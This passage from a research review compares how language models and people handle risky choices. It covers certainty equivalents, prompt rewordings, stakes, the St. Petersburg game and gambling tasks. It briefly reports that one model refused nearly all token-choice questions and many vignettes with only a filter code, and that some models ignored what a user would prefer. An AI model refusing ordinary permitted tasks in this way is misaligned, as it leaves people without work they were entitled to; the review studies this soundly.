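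The experiment with verbal probabilities is only partly usable, because the words did not always keep the odds the same, but it allows a rough check of whether wording can reverse the order of models. By their certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of 20, the five models keep the same order in two of the four rounds, and one adjacent pair swaps places in each of the other two. The order is much less stable for a 10% chance of 100. Mistral has the highest certainty equivalent for that gamble when the odds are in numbers, but in round 4, where both options use words, it ties for the lowest with two of the Qwen models.

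## The view that newer models calculate expected value

On this view, newer models look risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value of each option and pick the highest. Their choices also look stable, because rewording the question doesn't change the calculation. An agent that always follows expected value is risk-neutral by definition, but a general risk-neutral attitude should also appear when the odds aren't stated. A habit of calculating may not extend to those cases, because there would be no probabilities to multiply.

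Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities make the fullest case for this view. They measured how much models' certainty equivalents shifted under changes that should not matter, compared successive generations of models, and analysed the explanations models gave for their choices.

### Rewording one gamble

The stability tests used the price list described earlier, in which the model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers collected 50 answers at each amount. They varied the order of the options, the answer format (multiple choice, free text or JSON) and whether the model saw the eleven sure amounts one at a time or all together. They also wrote 37 "structural" rewordings, which changed the form of the prompt but kept its content. For example, they replaced "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", put the options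 in a table or a block of code, or wrote the instructions in the tone of a legal contract or a detective novel. Another 31 "semantic" versions tested the effect of an added sentence, such as a statement that it was Tuesday or that the user's poker group would see the model's answer.

The table gives results for four leading models, in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stayed the same. The other rows give the largest gap between certainty equivalents across versions of the prompt. For the structural and semantic changes, the gap covers only the 80% of versions that varied least.

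| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| One amount or all | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence (semantic) | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Rewording (structural) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stable answers, so Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four models. Mikaelson and colleagues call it substantially more stable than the others, but this looks like a slip, because the figures they cite in the same paragraph show the opposite. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts at once changed its certainty equivalent by almost 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's expected value, while the other three models' certainty equivalents did not change.

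The zeros are slightly weaker evidence of stability than they look. The list moves in steps of one token, so a true certainty equivalent that drifted between 9.1 and 9.9 would also produce a zero. The table also leaves out the most variable fifth of the rewordings, some of which may have changed a model's answers. Still, these three models were far steadier than the small models whose loss aversion and probability weighting changed so much when words replaced numbers. The three models also ran with their default reasoning settings, so they may have been able to do the calculation before answering.

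### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

To find out when this stability appeared, the researchers tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in three sizes (nano, mini and full-size). They varied the option order, the answer format, how the sure amounts were presented and whether the prompt asked for an explanation before the answer. These models did no reasoning outside their visible replies.

The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1, a risk premium of −24%, to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A perfectly risk-neutral player would also score 9.49 on this coarse list. The full-size models' answers varied less with each generation, both between repeats and between versions of the prompt. Within each generation, larger models were more stable than smaller ones.

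The smaller models moved towards neutrality less steadily. The nano model's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 for GPT-5.4, before all sizes of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of neutrality. But GPT-5.4 nano was also an exception to the trend towards lower sensitivity to the prompt, so stability and neutrality still moved together. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02, which the researchers call risk-seeking, although a player who chose at random when offered a sure 10 would also score 10.

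All fifteen models come from one company, and each generation probably differed from the last in several ways, including its training data and methods. Both trends could therefore have a common cause other than calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues mention greater scale and changes in later training as possible reasons for the gain in stability.

### Why calculation would explain both trends

As the models became less sensitive to the prompt, their choices converged on expected value. This convergence is better evidence that they calculate expected value than stability alone. Stability alone would be weak evidence because a model that accepted every sure amount of 7 or more would be just as stable, but risk-averse.

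If models are risk-neutral because they calculate expected value, making the calculation easier should bring them closer to neutrality. The early OpenAI models were closer to neutral when the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning first, and when they saw all eleven sure amounts together. The effect of reasoning is good evidence for the view, but the effect of the full list is more ambiguous. The risk-neutral switching point, 10, is also the middle of a list from 5 to 15, so a model that switched halfway down would look risk-neutral without calculating anything.

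Ge and colleagues provide independent support for this view from 20 models and a matched experiment with people. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models came close to choosing the option with the highest expected payoff, and were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses. They behaved similarly when they saw a gamble's past outcomes instead of its odds, so their method does not require stated probabilities. Conversational models were less rational, slightly more like people, and sensitive to all of these changes. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference, as we would expect if the reasoning models are calculating expected value.

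*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that as models grew larger, the value they placed on a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of the values they placed on its outcomes. This suggests that larger models value lotteries in a more orderly way, but it does not show that they are risk-neutral, because following expected utility is a looser requirement than following expected value. For example, an agent with square-root utility can follow expected utility perfectly and still be risk-averse.

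Mikaelson and colleagues also tested their explanation on cases where models were cautious. If calculation produces stability, models should be less stable when they depart from expected value, but this was only partly true. In three scenarios, the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is the whole range from the low payoff to the high one. In three matched scenarios, the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. The models were just as far from expected value in these, but the same changes moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06.

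The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable whenever the scenario lets it commit to a single rule, such as "maximise expected value" or "never risk closing the bridge". This seems more plausible than the claim that stability comes from calculation alone, though it rests on only six scenarios. In some of the unstable scenarios, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity. That sentence changes the task, so a model should respond to it.

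### Older models calculated too

Mikaelson and colleagues' own data count against a simple version of the view, that older models couldn't calculate expected value and newer ones can. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5, in 21 settings. Eight settings were versions of the token game, and the other thirteen were vignettes, or short stories, about decisions in areas such as medicine, farming and an AI system's own computing power.

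The payoffs in these settings differed in size and spread, which could affect choices regardless of the story. The researchers therefore first gave each model sixteen gambles that had no story, with expected values from $4 to $200 and four levels of spread. They used the answers to predict what the model would do with any gamble of a similar size and spread, and counted a setting as having an effect only if the model's choices clearly differed from that prediction.

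The trend towards expected value is strong in some model families and absent in others. The setting had an effect in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. Four families account for this fall, with the number of settings that had an effect dropping from 11 for Sonnet 4, 10 for GPT-4o, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for DeepSeek V3 to at most one for each of their successors. Nearly all of the 43 cases among newer models therefore come from the Llama, Kimi and GLM models. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were also more sensitive than their predecessors to the size and spread of bare gambles.

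The researchers then examined why models sometimes chose the option with the lower expected value. They collected all 13,538 such answers from the vignettes and from a token game with money attached, plus a sample of answers that followed expected value. Two other language models sorted the explanations into categories without being told which model had written them. A third model settled most of the cases where the two chose different categories.

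When older models went against expected value, they had usually calculated it but gave the story more weight. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Arithmetic mistakes explained at most 5% of these answers for any model outside the GLM family, and up to 11% within it. Newer models more often chose using the numbers alone. When GPT-4o picked the option with the higher expected value, 35% of its explanations ignored the story, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

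*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found a compatible result in earlier models. Whether a model calculated the expected value of its options had little to do with how strongly the wording of a scenario affected it. When the scenarios were purely mathematical, the effects of wording disappeared. Evidently, a persuasive story can still affect the choice of a model that calculates expected value, unless the model also treats that value as decisive.

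The better version of the view is that newer models more often act on an expected-value calculation that older models could already do. The coded explanations don't prove this because, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. They also come from stories and one token game, not from the 68 rewordings of a single gamble, so they are more direct evidence about consistency across settings than about stability across wordings.

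Another complication is that a gamble can have more than one expected value, depending on what the model averages. In one vignette, a pension fund can take a sure annual return for ten years or an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. The average return of the risky fund is 7%. But GPT-5.6 sometimes calculated the average final wealth instead:

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16.

A sure fund would need to return about 8% a year to match the risky fund's expected wealth. A model that maximises expected wealth should therefore prefer the risky fund to a sure 7.5%, while one that maximises the expected annual return should not. The researchers found 82 answers with a specialised calculation of this kind, mostly from newer models. In 29 of those answers, the model still chose the option with the lower expected value.

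### Higher stakes and other people's tokens

Raising the stakes gives the clearest evidence against a general policy of maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with an even chance of receiving half or one and a half times a base amount, which they raised in steps from 10 dollars to 10 million. They compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts. They stated the expected value in the prompt and asked for reasoning, so the test should have been easy for a model that followed expected value.

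Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium went from about −10% at 10 dollars to −24% at 10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about −5% to −15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to −8%. No sensible player could go beyond −50% with this gamble, so Sonnet 5 was about halfway to the limit at the highest stakes. Its answers imply a relative risk aversion (r) of about 0.7 at the lowest stakes and 1.9 at the highest. If r were constant, the premium would be the same at every level.

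These models may still have been calculating, but with a utility function in which the second 5 million dollars is worth less than the first. Or they may have copied people, who became more cautious in Holt and Laury's experiment as the stakes rose, or learned caution from alignment training. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, but they conclude that near-perfect stability on the small token gamble is not enough to show that a model follows expected value as a general policy.

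Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality at all stakes. But on the bare gambles, Llama became more cautious as the stakes rose from 4 to 200 dollars, and in at least some of the gambles with the widest spread, Qwen always took the sure amount, however small. The most likely reason for the difference is that the high-stakes prompt gave the models the expected value and they compared each offer with it. If so, their neutrality came from the prompt, and they would look quite different in a test that left that number out.

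One test also varied who would receive the tokens. A model chose for itself, or for a human user or another AI system whose preferences it had to estimate. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient. The table gives their certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of 20 tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
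| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

All five models were most cautious on behalf of a person. This is weaker evidence against the view than the effect of stakes, because the prompt asked what the person would want and most people are somewhat risk-averse. A model that calculates expected value for its own choices could sensibly give a lower answer for someone else. The four models that didn't distinguish between recipients, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, are arguably more surprising. They stayed at about 9.5 even for a person, which suggests that they applied expected value while giving little weight to what the person would prefer.

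Models also tended to become more cautious when the tokens had consequences, such as computing power or steering for an AI recipient, or 10 dollars a token for a person. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain token game, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 tokens when the tokens stood for computing power and by 1.06 when they stood for steering. GPT-5.6 Sol did not shift in any condition.

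### Stories, refusals and framing

Most of the current models stayed close to expected value in the vignettes, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in the pension fund vignette. In its explanations, Opus 5 correctly identified the fund with the higher expected return. In one response, it chose a sure 6% over the risky fund because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. This is ordinary risk aversion, and many financial advisers would agree with the choice.

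Opus 5 departed furthest from expected value in a vignette about its own autonomy. It could choose a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble's expected value is 45, but Opus 5 chose the sure 14. Its stated reason was, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." When the sure option was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the gamble's expected value as 45 and chose the gamble.

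It seems wrong to call Opus 5's choice risk-averse. The risk premium measures risk aversion only if the player wants more of whatever the gamble offers, and Opus 5 wrote that it did not. An agent that preferred less autonomy would choose the sure 14 even if it did not mind risk. The same problem may affect the vignette about a system's influence, which produced Opus 5's second-largest shift. The aversion to the pension gamble is easier to interpret, since a pension fund presumably benefits from higher returns.

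Mikaelson and colleagues find it striking that most newer models treat nearly every vignette as a numerical problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro did this even when the story raised legal duties or when each extra unit of a payoff was worth less than the last. This makes the models predictable, but people who entrust decisions to them may not want every unit of money or medicine to count the same.

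Claude Opus 5.5's refusals don't fit the trend either. The model refused every time when choosing tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of the time when choosing plain tokens for a person. It also refused 70% of the AI-related vignettes and 33% of those about human affairs. Neither the expected value nor the spread of a gamble explained when it refused. A model that only calculated expected value would have no reason to refuse, or to refuse far more often when the gamble came first, as Opus 5.5 did in the autonomy vignette. But the refusals came with a safety filter code and no explanation, so they may reveal little about how the model weighs risks.

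Wording also still affects the advice models give. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked models about high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds in terms of either gains or losses. The wording affected all seven models, some much more than others. In a closer test of three of them, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching between gains and losses changed the type of recommendation in 37% of matched comparisons. When the questions were rewritten in a conversational style, the figure was 34%. Random variation can't explain most of this, because repeated answers to the same conversational question disagreed only 7% of the time.

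A model that compared expected values would give the same advice in both versions. These three models are older than the ones that were stable in the token gamble, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that the newest models' stability on a bare gamble may not extend to other questions, such as one about a serious decision that a user describes in their own words.

### What even odds leave out

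Nearly all of this evidence from Mikaelson and colleagues comes from gambles with two equally likely outcomes, as they acknowledge. The expected value of such a gamble is the midpoint between the two payoffs, so a model could get it by averaging them and ignoring the probabilities. Researchers would need to use other odds to distinguish this shortcut from a real calculation. For example, a 30% chance of 20 tokens has an expected value of 6, while the midpoint is still 10.

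Testing only even odds also misses a large part of human risk preference. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people are mildly cautious about a 50% chance of 20 but strongly risk-seeking about a 1% chance of 1,000. A model could match expected value on the first and still overvalue the second as much as people do. This gap is serious because, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, small chances of extreme outcomes are especially important for safety.

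They also expect that the answers could change if the choice were described as giving up a sure amount instead of picking between A and B. Risk aversion is hard to distinguish from having little use for more tokens, but this matters less for the risk-neutral models, because a model that maximises the number of tokens shows no sign of either.

### A game with infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game puts small chances of enormous prizes at the centre. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 2 dollars, heads for the first time on the second pays 4, and the prize doubles with each further toss. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible length of game adds exactly 1 dollar to the expected value:

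(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, so someone who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play. People typically offer a small amount, which risk aversion can explain. For a player with logarithmic utility (r = 1) and no other wealth, the certainty equivalent of the game is 4 dollars.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay and told them to answer with only a number. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount, with a median of 10 dollars. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of 20 dollars. Taken alone, these answers look human and are far from what an expected-value calculation would give.

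The researchers then ended the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about a million) if no heads had appeared. Each of the 20 tosses still adds 1 dollar to the expected value and the final prize adds one more, for a total of 21. At a temperature of 0.7, Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematics, which in nearly all cases meant an answer of exactly 21. (The category also includes infinite or impossible answers.)

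The shorter game can never pay more than the original for the same tosses, so nobody should pay more for it. A model that offers 10 dollars for the full game and 21 for the shortened one breaks this rule. A cautious person would have no reason to do this, because someone who puts almost no value on a tiny chance of a huge prize would value the two games about equally. The pattern makes more sense if models use expected value when it gives a usable number and something else otherwise. They might, for instance, repeat a typical human answer, because the St. Petersburg game is three centuries old and much discussed.

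Asking the models to work out the expected value before naming a price had little effect on the original game, where only 5 of the 28 then gave an infinite answer. But in other versions, the price seemed to depend on the calculation. In one, the player had 10,000 dollars and could play 100 times, so could afford at most 100 dollars a game. At a temperature of zero, 15 models offered that maximum or gave another extreme answer, and 22 did after calculating the expected value. Paying 100 dollars a game would be reckless, because a player would lose money over the 100 games well over 95% of the time. A model that follows expected value here is not acting like a cautious investor, even if it offered only 10 dollars for a single game.

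Huang and colleagues also varied the player's wealth and occupation, expecting that a human-like player would pay somewhat more when richer. Only 5 of the 28 models did this when given 100 or 10,000 dollars. When told they were a farm produce sorter, a nurse or an information systems manager, only 4 to 6 models raised their price with the income of the job. Adding "Imagine you are a human" moved 23 of 112 response patterns closer to the human one at a temperature of zero, but left most unchanged. In three pairs of Qwen models, instruction tuning lowered the price in about half the comparisons, while about 70% of the response patterns did not change.

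These tests provide better evidence that models respond unlike a cautious person than of how people would respond. The researchers took the human pattern from earlier studies rather than giving people the same questions, and a person who knew some probability theory might also answer 21 for the shortened game. Most of the models had their reasoning modes switched off, and the answer had to be a bare number, so the study does not directly show how they reached it. The researchers also excluded models that could not work out the expected value of the game, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The figure of 26 out of 28 therefore covers only models that could do the calculation, and it would probably be lower for language models in general.

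## Whether models take risks as people do

A model can resemble people in three ways, and can do so in one without the others. Its average score can match theirs, its scores can vary as much as scores do from one person to the next, and it can respond as people do when the odds change. In the balloon game, if every model planned 28 pumps on every balloon, their average for blue balloons would match the human average, but their scores would not vary as people's do. People also pump yellow and orange balloons less, and these models would not. The older CogBench models that never pumped or never stopped also behaved the same way whatever the colour.

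### The same average

The bomb-risk game is similar to the balloon game but simpler. The player decides once how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns a reward, but one hides a bomb, and a player who opens it loses everything. A player who opens k boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100, so the expected reward is k(100 − k)/100, which is highest at 50 boxes.

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play this game 30 times each and compared them with people who had played it on a platform for classroom experiments. Both chatbots usually opened 50 boxes, which was also the most common choice among people. People's choices varied much more, however, and a distinct group opened only one box.

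The researchers then drew one answer from a chatbot and one from a person, and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 did at least as well as a randomly chosen person in this game. But as they point out, a chatbot that always gives the most common human answer can never lose this test, while a real person often will. The test therefore rewards typical answers and doesn't measure variety. Because 50 is also the answer that maximises expected value, the result, now mainly of historical interest, can't show whether the chatbots imitated people or calculated the answer.

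Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lotteries on which people's choices match expected value less closely. The human data came from earlier surveys of 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered the same questions in the role of each participant, given that person's city, age, gender, education and income. The researchers asked every question three times, kept the majority answer and estimated the coefficient of relative risk aversion, r. In the table, the number in brackets is the certainty equivalent that r implies for an even chance of 20 or 0.5, a gamble with an expected value of 10.25.

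| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 (7.3) | 1.39 (1.7) | 0.64 (5.6) |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 (4.7) | 1.62 (1.3) | 0.51 (6.6) |
| Dhaka | 0.31 (8.2) | 0.83 (4.2) | 0.80 (4.4) |
| Nanjing | 0.13 (9.4) | 0.36 (7.8) | 0.23 (8.8) |

GPT-4o was more cautious than the people it role-played in every city, often by a wide margin. o1-mini was closer to the participants in each city, though only barely in Dhaka, where they were all male taxi drivers. In Hong Kong, o1-mini was less risk-averse than the participants, although Song and colleagues summarise both models as more risk-averse than people.

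The prompt told the models to compare expected values and then give only their choice. GPT-4o therefore could not write out the calculation, whereas o1-mini reasons in hidden text before it answers. This may be why o1-mini matched people's choices better, rather than any better understanding of the participants. Calculation would bring a model closer to risk neutrality, and people in three of the four cities were only mildly or moderately risk-averse. In Hong Kong, where people were most risk-averse, the same tendency would make o1-mini take more risk than they did.

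Some of GPT-4o's apparent caution may also be noise. In the Sydney and Hong Kong questions, a risk-neutral player takes the gamble eight times out of nine, so someone who answered at random would take the sure amount about half the time and look very risk-averse. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's list, on which a risk-neutral player picks the safer option four times out of ten, so random answers would exaggerate risk aversion less. GPT-4o differed most from people in Sydney and Hong Kong and least in Nanjing, as we would expect if it answered somewhat randomly.

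The choice of formula can matter even more than the choice of questions. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices. People's exponent for the value of money was 0.87 in the first version, much like that of the leading models, and 0.04 in the second. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.04 means that a person would trade an even chance of winning 20 dollars for far less than a cent. The two versions fitted about equally well, but Ge and colleagues prefer the first because the second cannot separate loss aversion from random choice when a question involves only losses. Researchers who reported only the second would have concluded that people are vastly more risk-averse than models.

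Comparing raw choices avoids this problem. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, people and copies of Llama-3.3-70B foraged for food at one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater chance of a predator attack, which players had to learn from experience. Over the last 60 solo trials, the average location was 4.94 for 764 people and 4.26 for 100 runs of the model. Llama was more cautious, but only by half a human standard deviation. If people's averages follow a bell curve, about three in ten people were more cautious than Llama.

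### Prompts in another language

Song and colleagues found that Chinese prompts made the models worse at imitating people in Hong Kong and Nanjing, even though those people had mostly answered the surveys in Chinese. The table shows how far each model's r was from the human value.

| Model and city | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hong Kong | 0.86 too high | 0.89 too high |
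| GPT-4o, Nanjing | 0.23 too high | 0.82 too high |
| o1-mini, Hong Kong | 0.26 too low | 0.38 too low |
| o1-mini, Nanjing | 0.10 too high | 0.12 too high |

The error grew in all four cases, but only GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing changed greatly. Its implied certainty equivalent for the gamble above fell from 7.8 to 3.4. o1-mini's answers for Hong Kong became bolder, so using Chinese did not make the models more cautious in every case.

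Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English miss cultural cues in Chinese. That is possible, but they compared only one English prompt with one translation. Small changes in English wording had already shifted the answers of models from this period, so rewording the English prompt might have changed GPT-4o's answers as much as the translation did. Researchers would need several prompts in each language to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

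### The same spread between individuals

When a language model takes a risk task, it is not obvious whether an individual is one run of the model, one model among many, or one persona. The measured spread in risk-taking depends on this choice.

Repeated runs give the narrowest spread. The average locations of Llama's 100 runs had a standard deviation of 0.70, about half the human figure of 1.36. But repeated runs of one model are not a sample of individuals, and Mei and colleagues rightly say that such a difference between their chatbots and people is uninformative by itself. Part of the 0.70 also comes from the attacks rather than from differences in caution, because each run met its own sequence of them.

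Comparing different models is closer to comparing different people. The six models in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* fell within a narrow part of the range that 100 people covered. But a sample of six would often miss the extremes by chance, even if models in general varied as much as people.

Researchers can use personas to produce almost any spread of risk preferences they want. The foraging study ran Llama 800 times, each time with one of three personas in the prompt, and got these results.

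| Players | Number | Average location | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 764 | 4.94 | 1.36 |
| Llama without a persona | 100 | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| Llama with personas | 800 | 5.48 | 1.89 |
| of which risk-averse | 200 | 3.11 | 0.88 |
| of which neutral | 200 | 4.45 | 0.52 |
| of which risky | 400 | 7.18 | 0.60 |

With personas, Llama's choices were riskier on average and more varied than people's. They were riskier because half the runs used the risky persona. With equal numbers of runs for each persona, the average would have been 4.91, almost exactly the human figure. The standard deviation would still have been about 1.8, because the three personas' averages are so far apart. Within each persona, the runs differed much less than people do. Adjusting the proportions of personas and toning down their descriptions would therefore be enough to match the human average and spread,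 and such a match would not show whether the model has learned how people vary.

A persona can also exaggerate the effect of risk preference on a model's behaviour. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people first chose among gambles for real stakes and then played a two-player race in which they could act safely or unsafely. The most and least risk-accepting groups differed by only about five percentage points in how often they played unsafely, which could easily be chance. A risk label in the prompt had a large effect on models, including the three for which the researchers also controlled for the game's own risk. People with different attitudes to risk may behave alike once they are absorbed in a game, while a model told that it loves risk can treat the label as an instruction throughout.

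Describing people by their age, gender, education and income steers the model less. Song and colleagues found that the model's estimates of r formed similar bell shapes in every city, while the human estimates differed more in shape and sometimes almost had two peaks. However, their equation predicts r from those four details. If the plotted estimates come from it, as they appear to, two people with identical details get the same r even if they chose differently. The plots would then leave out most of what makes one person more cautious than another.

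### The same response to changing odds

The Cambridge Gambling Task is well suited to testing whether models take risks as people do, because the player sees the odds before betting. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* used it alongside the Iowa Gambling Task and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The researchers recruited 360 participants at two universities in Xi'an, 120 for each task, with an average age of 19. Participants earned about 30 yuan, half fixed and the rest dependent on their score. Five models received the same instructions and a record of their earlier rounds, and gave a reason before each choice.

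All five models beat people on the Iowa Gambling Task, and all except DeepSeek-R1 also beat them on card sorting. Results on the Cambridge task were more mixed. The task had 64 rounds, and the score reset to 100 points after every eight rounds. In each round, the player guessed which colour of box hid a coin and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score. A correct guess added the bet to the score and a wrong one subtracted it.

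If the more common colour hides the coin with probability p, a bet of a share b changes the score on average by b(2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above one half, so the largest bet always has the highest expected value. A risk-neutral player bets 95% at odds of 6:4 and also at 9:1. A cautious player adjusts. With logarithmic utility (r = 1), the best bet is the one that maximises

p ln(1 + b) + (1 − p) ln(1 − b),

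and the solution is b = 2p − 1, or 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. From the five bets on offer, this player would pick 25% at 6:4, 50% at 7:3 and 8:2, and 75% at 9:1.

People behaved much more like the cautious player. The table also gives the researchers' median estimate of risk aversion (ρ) and the standardised difference from people (Cohen's d). By convention, a d of 0.8 is large.

| Player | Bets from 6:4 to 9:1 | Total score | Median ρ | Risk aversion compared with people |
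|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 25%, rising steeply | | 6.4 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% throughout | Higher | 0.002 | Lower by 5.47 |
| o4-mini | About 90% throughout | Higher | 0.009 | Lower by 4.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% throughout | Higher | 0.36 | Lower by 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | Generally below 50% | Similar | 513 | Higher by 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly below 30%, more at the best odds | Lower | 693 | Higher by 2.61 |

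The researchers conclude that all the models adjusted their bets to the odds less than people did. For o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, this is what maximising expected value requires. GPT-4o's bets were too small for a risk-neutral player, and a player with constant relative risk aversion would have raised them as the odds improved. GPT-4o may have followed a rule of thumb, such as betting a moderate amount whatever the odds. Its bets stayed mostly flat when the researchers varied its prompt in 19 ways, including different temperatures, multiplied scores and risk-taking or risk-averse roles.

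A high score in this task does not show good judgement about risk. If each of the eight possible box ratios comes up once between resets, a player who always bets 95% on the more common colour finishes with about 2,060 points on average, but with 14 or fewer nearly two-thirds of the time. A few very large wins account for the average. The models did guess the colour better than people. They almost always picked the more common one, which people often failed to do when the ratio was 6:4.

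The fitted values of ρ are less informative than the bets. In the researchers' formula, a player with score S values a bet at

p ln(1 + S(1 + b)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + ρS(1 − b)),

where p is now the player's own estimate of the chance of winning. A tiny ρ means that a loss hardly matters, which fits o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But once ρ is large, raising it further adds the same amount to the value of every bet and leaves the choice between them unchanged. At a score of 100, any ρ above about 5 favours almost the same bets. The difference between 6.4 for people and 513 for GPT-4o therefore says very little about how much more cautious GPT-4o was. The standardised differences do not follow from the published means and standard deviations of ρ either, perhaps because the researchers calculated them on a logarithmic scale.

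The formula may also explain why the models seemed to distort probabilities more than people did. One parameter controls both how reliably a player picks the more common colour and how likely the player thinks that colour is to win. A model that always picks the more common colour gets a value near the maximum, which counts as a distorted belief.

Llama's response to danger in the foraging game was much closer to that of people. When facing the more dangerous of two predators, people moved back from an average location of 5.66 to 4.23, a shift of 1.43, and Llama without a persona moved back from 5.01 to 3.49, a shift of 1.52. The model was more cautious and less varied than people, but it adjusted to the risk by about the same amount.

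Models and people were less alike in how they responded to individual outcomes. When players later foraged in pairs, people moved forward by about 0.17 places after a safe trial and back by 0.19 after an attack, with the distance from their partner held constant. The Llama runs with personas hardly moved after either. Among older models, GPT-3.5 opened fewer boxes in the round after finding a bomb, as people did, but its change was larger. GPT-4 usually still opened 50.

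Ge and colleagues gave 360 paid participants in the United States and 20 models several versions of the same gambles, to test how each responded to many changes at once. For each version, they recorded how often people and each model chose a given option. If the two sets of percentages rise and fall together, their correlation is close to 1. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with a player who always maximises expected value.

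People's choices correlated with that player's at just 0.14. The researchers attribute this to their choice of gambles, which emphasised cases where people depart from expected value. On such gambles, a model that follows expected value will almost inevitably look unlike people, and a more ordinary selection might have given a higher correlation.

When the question listed past outcomes instead of odds, people's choices moved closer to expected value, while those of the leading models moved away from it. The conversational models were also strongly affected by the order of options and by whether the question was worded in terms of gains or losses, whereas people were more like the reasoning models in both respects.

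### Which people to compare with

Whether a model is more cautious than people depends on which people it is compared with. The human values of r in the four cities ranged from 0.13 to 0.77. When GPT-4o played residents of Nanjing, its value was 0.36, which was higher than that of real people in Nanjing but lower than the values for real people in Sydney and Hong Kong. Some of the variation between cities probably comes from the different lotteries, but the samples also differed a great deal. For example, 86% of participants in Nanjing had a degree, compared with none in Dhaka.

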